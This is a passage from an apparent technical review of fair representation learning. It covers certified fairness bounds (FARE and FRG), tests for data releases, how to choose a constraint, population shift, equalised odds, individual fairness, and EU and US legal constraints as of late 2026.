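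**FARE.** Jovanović and colleagues avoid estimating a distribution by restricting the release. A decision tree divides people into k cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same features. The best adversary then only has to choose a group for each cell, so its balanced accuracy is

Σ P(cell i) · max( P(Z = 0 | cell i) / (2p₀), P(Z = 1 | cell i) / (2p₁) ).

The holder estimates the group sizes from the training rows, then counts the rows from each group in each cell of a second set. The holder replaces each estimate with a cautious confidence limit, averages the results over a third set, and adds a margin for sampling error. The resulting limit on the gap holds with 95% confidence if the rows are independent and come from the same population.

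On a health insurance dataset, a classifier trained on one representation reached 79.3% accuracy, with a measured gap of 26.2 points and a certified limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the limit. Certified limits can be much looser than this. For five new prediction tasks on the same data, the measured gaps were at most 5 points, but the limits ranged from 12 to 57. The limits become tighter with more data.

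A data holder can also use the counting procedure without the tree by grouping already repaired features into cells and releasing only the cells. When the target has few values, counting combinations of cell and label gives a certificate for the joint constraint.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) present FRG in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. The holder chooses the largest acceptable gap and the acceptable probability of exceeding it. FRG learns a representation and an adversary on one part of the data, then uses the adversary's results on a held-out part to compute an upper confidence limit on the gap. If the limit is too high, FRG returns no representation.

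In tests on three datasets, the method was allowed a 10% chance of failure and kept the gap within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs. On Adult, the limits ranged from 4 to 16 points. The method also returned a representation at least 90% of the time. Most of the six competing methods broke the limit more often, even after tuning on validation data. But each setting had only 20 runs, and even 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

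The main weakness is that the guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, but the method uses a trained one. The confidence level therefore accounts for sampling error but not for leaks the trained adversary missed. Luo and colleagues considered bounds that need no adversary, but found them too loose to be useful. Of the three methods, only FARE requires neither an accurate model of the data nor a near-perfect adversary.

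### An order for the tests

Tests that need little computation come first, because they find many errors before the holder trains a model. They all need new rows, transformed exactly as the holder will transform future applicants' data. If transforming new people's features requires artificial targets, as in stacked transport, the holder should test those transformed features as well as the released training rows.

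1. **Look for revealing values.** List any value or narrow range that is common in one group and rare in the other. A binary column that the holder forgot to round will fail here.
2. **Compare means and covariances.** Differences larger than sampling error suggest that the maps fit the training rows too closely, often because a group is small. Agreement is not a pass, as the two-peak example shows.
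3. **Check the adversaries.** Train them on the original features first. In the running example, a good one should reach about 84%. Then add an artificial column that equals 1 for 55% of one group and 45% of the other to the repaired features. An adversary that misses either signal is too weak to support a release.
4. **Predict Z from X̃.** Use several types of model, including boosted trees, neural networks and nearest neighbours, and judge the release by the most successful. A balanced accuracy well below 50% is also a failure, because reversing the guesses would put it above 50%.
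5. **Test the target.** For the joint constraint, predict Z from X̃ and Ỹ together. For the conditional-expectation constraint, compare the errors with and without Z, and then the groups' fitted means. If only flexible models detect a difference, the maps have probably missed a curved relation.
6. **Compute a certificate.** Compare it with the largest gap the holder is willing to accept. If the certificate is too high although every adversary failed, the holder has not shown that the release is unfair, but it cannot promise that it is fair. More test rows or fewer cells may lower the limit.

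A holder who fails a test, adjusts the maps and tries again on the same rows will eventually pass by luck. If an unfair release has a 10% chance of passing each time, ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance of passing at least once. For this reason, Luo and colleagues allow only one attempt. A holder who wants several attempts should reserve a separate set of rows for each, or raise the required confidence to account for the number of attempts.

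## Choosing a constraint and keeping it in force

Before running these tests, the data holder has to decide which constraint the release must satisfy, which depends largely on who will use the data. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes malicious users, who want to discriminate, from accuracy-driven users, who only want good predictions. Independent features restrain both kinds as long as neither has Z. Once users have Z, the holder can still restrain the accuracy-driven ones by changing the target, but it needs contracts and audits for the malicious ones.

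### Five questions

All three constraints require independent features, so the questions only decide what happens to the target.

1. Will users have Z when they train or predict? They have it if they can look it up or work it out. If so, the target has to change. If not, independent features already give parity for new people, and the original target can stay unless question 2 or 3 rules it out.
2. Will users see individual labels from the holder? If they bring their own labels, the holder cannot change them. Only the representation-only constraint is then available, and parity depends on keeping Z from the users. If the holder supplies the labels and someone might use the rows to infer people's groups, it should choose the joint constraint.
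3. Is the target fixed in advance? If not, the holder should choose the joint constraint. If it is fixed and users will not have Z, the representation-only constraint is enough and the last two questions do not arise.
4. Is the target binary? If so, the holder should choose the joint constraint and redraw the labels. The pair reading of the conditional-expectation constraint is equivalent for a binary target, so it offers no cheaper alternative.
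5. Do users need anything beyond average predictions, such as percentiles? If so, the holder should choose the joint constraint. If not, the conditional-expectation constraint is enough, provided the holder uses the pair reading and shifts the targets.

A data holder who cannot answer the first three questions should choose the joint constraint. With redrawn labels and plenty of rows, it does not reduce accuracy for attribute-blind users. But anyone who has to compare predictions with what happened to particular people will still need the original labels.

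### Three cases

Suppose a lender's data team prepares data for colleagues who will build an internal scoring model to predict whether borrowers repay. The modelling team sees transformed features and repayment records but cannot open the application forms, so it does not have Z. The target is fixed. The labels make it easier to infer people's groups, but only a few employees see them, and the lender can control how those employees use them. The lender should choose the representation-only constraint and keep the real repayment records, so it can check predicted losses against actual ones. If the modelling team can look up a customer's sex in another system, it does have Z, and the lender should redraw the labels, since the target is binary.

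**A public research dataset.** A statistics agency wants to publish a survey of workers' pay, hours and education. It cannot know who will download the file, which column they will predict or what other records they hold, so it should choose the joint constraint and transport all the columns together as one vector. Transforming a new person's features this way requires their target, which is unknown, but this does not matter to researchers who only analyse the published rows. The release is useless for studying the pay gap between groups, because the transformation removes it. For that work, the agency could give approved researchers controlled access to the original data. A certificate is more valuable here than in the other two cases because the agency cannot recall a public file.

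Suppose an insurer shares claims data with partners who will predict the average yearly cost of a claim and who already know each customer's sex, the protected attribute Z. Hiding sex in the data would therefore achieve little. A contract fixes the numerical target, and the partners need only averages, so the insurer should choose the conditional-expectation constraint and shift the targets. The contract should also forbid partners from using sex directly in their pricing rules.

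The insurer needs the joint constraint instead if a partner also wants to base reserves on the 95th percentile of costs and costs vary more for one sex than for the other. Equal averages would then leave those percentiles unequal.

### New people and their groups

Parity holds for new people only if their features are transformed with the map for their own group. Xu and Strohmer criticise methods that correct finished predictions because those methods need Z attached to every record until the last step. A fair representation needs Z only for the transformation, but Z must still be collected for as long as the models are in use.

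The safest arrangement is for the holder to collect features and group directly from applicants and pass on only X̃. A user who sends the original features to the holder and receives the transformed ones back can compare the two and infer the group.

Guessing the group works much less well than knowing it. In the running example, the best guess from the original feature X is group 1 when X is above 0 and group 0 otherwise. With groups guessed this way, the lender's model, 1 + 2X̃, approves 0.1% of group 0 and 16% of group 1, instead of 16% of each. The members of group 0 who would be approved if the groups were known are exactly those with X above 0, and the guess puts all of them in group 1.

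Applicants may also have a reason to misreport their group. Someone with X = 0 receives a prediction of 3 as a member of group 0 and −1 as a member of group 1, so the holder needs a reliable record of Z. If the holder rounds binary features at random, it should also save each person's result, because rejected applicants could otherwise reapply until they get a better draw.

### Joined columns

Adding a column that depends on Z, such as a first name, can bring back the group differences under any of the three constraints. Adding a column that is independent of Z on its own can also bring them back.

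Lechner and colleagues give an example with eight equally likely people, four in each group, and two yes-or-no features. Each feature equals 1 for half of each group, so neither reveals anything about the group by itself. But the two features agree for everyone in the first group and disagree for everyone in the second:

| First feature | Second feature | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First |
| 0 | 0 | First |
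| 1 | 0 | Second |
| 0 | 1 | Second |

Suppose the holder releases the first feature as X̃, with a target Ỹ equal to X̃ plus noise that has the same distribution in both groups. This release satisfies the joint constraint and therefore the other two. But a user who already has the second feature can combine it with X̃ to identify everyone's group, and a lender that approves people whose features agree would accept all of the first group and none of the second. Testing the second feature alone would not reveal the problem. The holder has to run the adversary on both features and, if it identifies the group, transform them together.

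Using the original features can cause the same problem. Suppose a partner in the running example joins its own copy of X to a release with shifted or redrawn targets, and trains on X instead of X̃. Its best model's average predictions differ by 1.8 between the groups if it leaves out Z, but the gap disappears if it includes Z, because X and Z together determine X̃. A partner that drops the sensitive attribute to be fair would therefore make its predictions less equal.

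Xu and Strohmer present the ability to combine models as an advantage of fair representations. They note that if one organisation corrects its predictions and a second uses those predictions alongside other inputs, the second organisation needs Z again and the first correction becomes meaningless. The same objection applies to a fair representation once a user adds a column that the holder did not transform.

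### Population shift

The holder fits its maps to one population, and the guarantee may fail in another. Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can guarantee parity for every population. If a yes-or-no classifier does not give everyone in a set of possible people the same answer, then however those people are divided into two non-empty groups, some probability distribution over them makes the gap between the groups' acceptance rates larger than 90 percentage points.

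A classifier that gives both answers must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If the new population is half such accepted people and half such rejected people, the two groups' acceptance rates are 100% and 0%. Every non-constant representation allows at least one such classifier, so none is safe against every shift. The theorem also covers maps that differ by group, because each person's group is part of their description.

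This worst case does not contradict the earlier guarantees. Lechner and colleagues accept that parity is achievable when the holder knows the distribution of the people whom users will score. They doubt that the holder often knows it, since each university programme or bank branch attracts different applicants.

Statistical parity compares the groups' acceptance rates, so a change in group sizes alone leaves it intact. One of their illustrations is misleading on this point. They describe a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants, and suggest that the changed ratio undermines parity. Their proof relies instead on a change in which members of each group apply.

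For smaller shifts, the damage has a limit. Let s_0 and s_1 be the total variation distances between the old and new distributions of the original features in groups 0 and 1. By the triangle inequality, every attribute-blind classifier satisfies

new gap ≤ old gap + s_0 + s_1.

Suppose the average of X in group 1 of the running example rises from 1 to 1.5. The old map still subtracts 1, so X̃ now averages 0.5 in that group. The lender's approval rate stays at 16% in group 0 but rises to 31% in group 1, a gap of 15 points, which is within the bound of 20. If both groups' averages had risen by 0.5, the approval rates would have stayed equal.

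The holder should therefore test new applicants' transformed features regularly and refit the maps when an adversary succeeds. The holder can keep the common distribution and change only the maps to it. In the example, subtracting 1.5 instead of 1 in group 1 restores parity, and no user has to retrain a model. Users still need to check accuracy, because the relation between features and target may have changed too.

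### Equalised odds and unequal base rates

A holder can keep parity in force and still face the objection that it is the wrong goal. The main rival criterion, equalised odds, requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in every group. The TPR is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the classifier accepts, and the FPR is the share of people with a negative outcome whom it accepts. If a share p_z of group z has a positive outcome, the acceptance rate in that group is

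p_z · TPR + (1 − p_z) · FPR.

Under equalised odds, the acceptance rates of two groups therefore differ by

(p_0 − p_1)(TPR − FPR).

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make its decisions no better than random.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* illustrates the conflict with a hypothetical bank that has 6,000 mortgage applicants from an experienced workforce, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 from a young workforce, a tenth of whom would. A classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups accepts 33% of the experienced applicants and 17% of the young ones. If the bank instead accepts a third of each group, at least 467 of the 667 young applicants it accepts will not repay on time. If it accepts a tenth of each, it turns away at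 least 1,400 experienced applicants who would have repaid on time.

Equalised odds, unlike parity, requires reliable records of who was actually qualified. If past discrimination has distorted the labels, equal error rates measured against them preserve the distortion. The choice therefore depends partly on how far the holder trusts its labels. The same paper recommends checking for unequal base rates before enforcing parity.

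*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) studies the general form of equalised odds, which requires the prediction to be independent of Z among people with the same outcome Y. A perfect predictor meets this condition even when base rates differ, but the condition can still reduce accuracy. If X is independent of Z given Y, and every combination of outcome and group can occur, a predictor that meets the condition cannot be more informative about Y than the best predictor that uses X alone. Xu's method adds a penalty during training, so a data holder cannot impose it on models that others train.

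A holder also cannot easily guarantee equalised odds through the data. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks with different yes-or-no labels on the same population, where the base rates differ between groups in at least one task. They prove that, unless the tasks are opposites, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks while forcing every classifier to satisfy equalised odds on both. If one task is to predict who repays and the other who defaults, releasing the repayment label alone meets both requirements. Parity has the advantage that the holder can secure it for attribute-blind models without knowing the task.

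### Treating similar people alike

Parity also conflicts with individual fairness, since an applicant with X = 0 can receive either of two predictions. Xu and Strohmer (2024) prove that adding zero-mean random noise to the fair predictions does not remove the conflict with the strict version of individual fairness, because the average outcomes of equally qualified people still differ.

Their partial remedy uses the looser version, with ε as the limit on the difference between ideal predictions and δ as the limit on the difference between outcomes. Let L be the furthest that full parity moves anyone's prediction. Two people who start within ε end up at most ε + 2L apart, so full parity is acceptable if 2L ≤ δ − ε. Otherwise, the holder can safely move a fraction

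(δ − ε) / (2L)

of the way along the frontier. For example, suppose two groups of equal size have predictions that differ only in their average, by 2. Full parity moves everyone by 1, so L = 1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, the holder can go halfway, which leaves a gap of 1 between the groups' averages.

The remedy can be demanding because L depends on the most extreme case. For linear regression on the law school data, Xu and Strohmer estimated L at 0.96, so full parity is certain to be acceptable only if δ exceeds ε by at least 1.92. For a neural network that predicted 11 quantities in the crime data, L was 5.8.

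They also extend the result to transformed features, which matters more to a data holder. Suppose the maps move no one's features by more than L, and a user's model gives predictions within δ of each other to people whose transformed features are within ε of each other. Then people whose original features are within ε − 2L of each other also receive predictions within δ of each other. In the running example, everyone's feature moves by 1, so the result guarantees nothing unless ε is greater than 2.

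Xu and Strohmer defend parity on the grounds that it treats people alike if they hold similar positions within their own groups. They compare this to proportional equality, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, and argue that parity addresses long-term structural differences while individual fairness focuses on short-term consequences. Maximising accuracy under parity also rules out the careless selection that Dwork and colleagues warned about.

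This argument is persuasive when the groups' features differ because of unequal opportunities. If one group had less coaching for a test, rank within the group may measure ability better than the raw score. The argument is much weaker when a prediction determines a person's medical care. Equalising the predicted risk of breast cancer between men and women would send men for needless screening and leave some women without screening they need.

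### The law in late 2026

The holder needs Z to build the maps, and European law restricts the use of some sensitive attributes. The General Data Protection Regulation treats data about race, religion, health and some other matters as special categories, but not data about sex or age. The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must be exceptional and strictly necessary. The European Commission had proposed requiring only necessity, but legislators restored the strict test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

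Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists several conditions on the permission, which is now in Article 4a: synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the organisation must limit re-use, keep the data secure, and delete it once the bias is corrected. Deletion is easy after a one-off release but awkward for a scoring service that needs every new applicant's group. The regulation also keeps the safeguards of the old Article 10(5), including its ban on access by other parties, so a holder cannot use this permission to give Z to its partners.

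Some data holders may fall outside the permission. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, cover those who develop an AI system or model and those who use a system. They cover a lender with its own scoring model, but may not cover a statistics agency that only publishes a table. Data protection law still applies alongside the Act. The amendments are already in force, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028.

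In the United States, the main legal risk is that the maps treat people differently by group. Section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Moving job applicants' test scores onto a barycenter looks like such an adjustment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, so using separate maps for each group in a live scoring model carries a similar risk.

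An employer cannot defend itself simply by saying that it wanted to avoid disparate impact. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because pass rates differed by race. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, holding that an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Xu and Strohmer's 2023 paper reverses this outcome by citing the case as one in which the Court ruled the unequal test results illegal.

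Section 703(k) of Title VII prohibits employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and employees can still sue.
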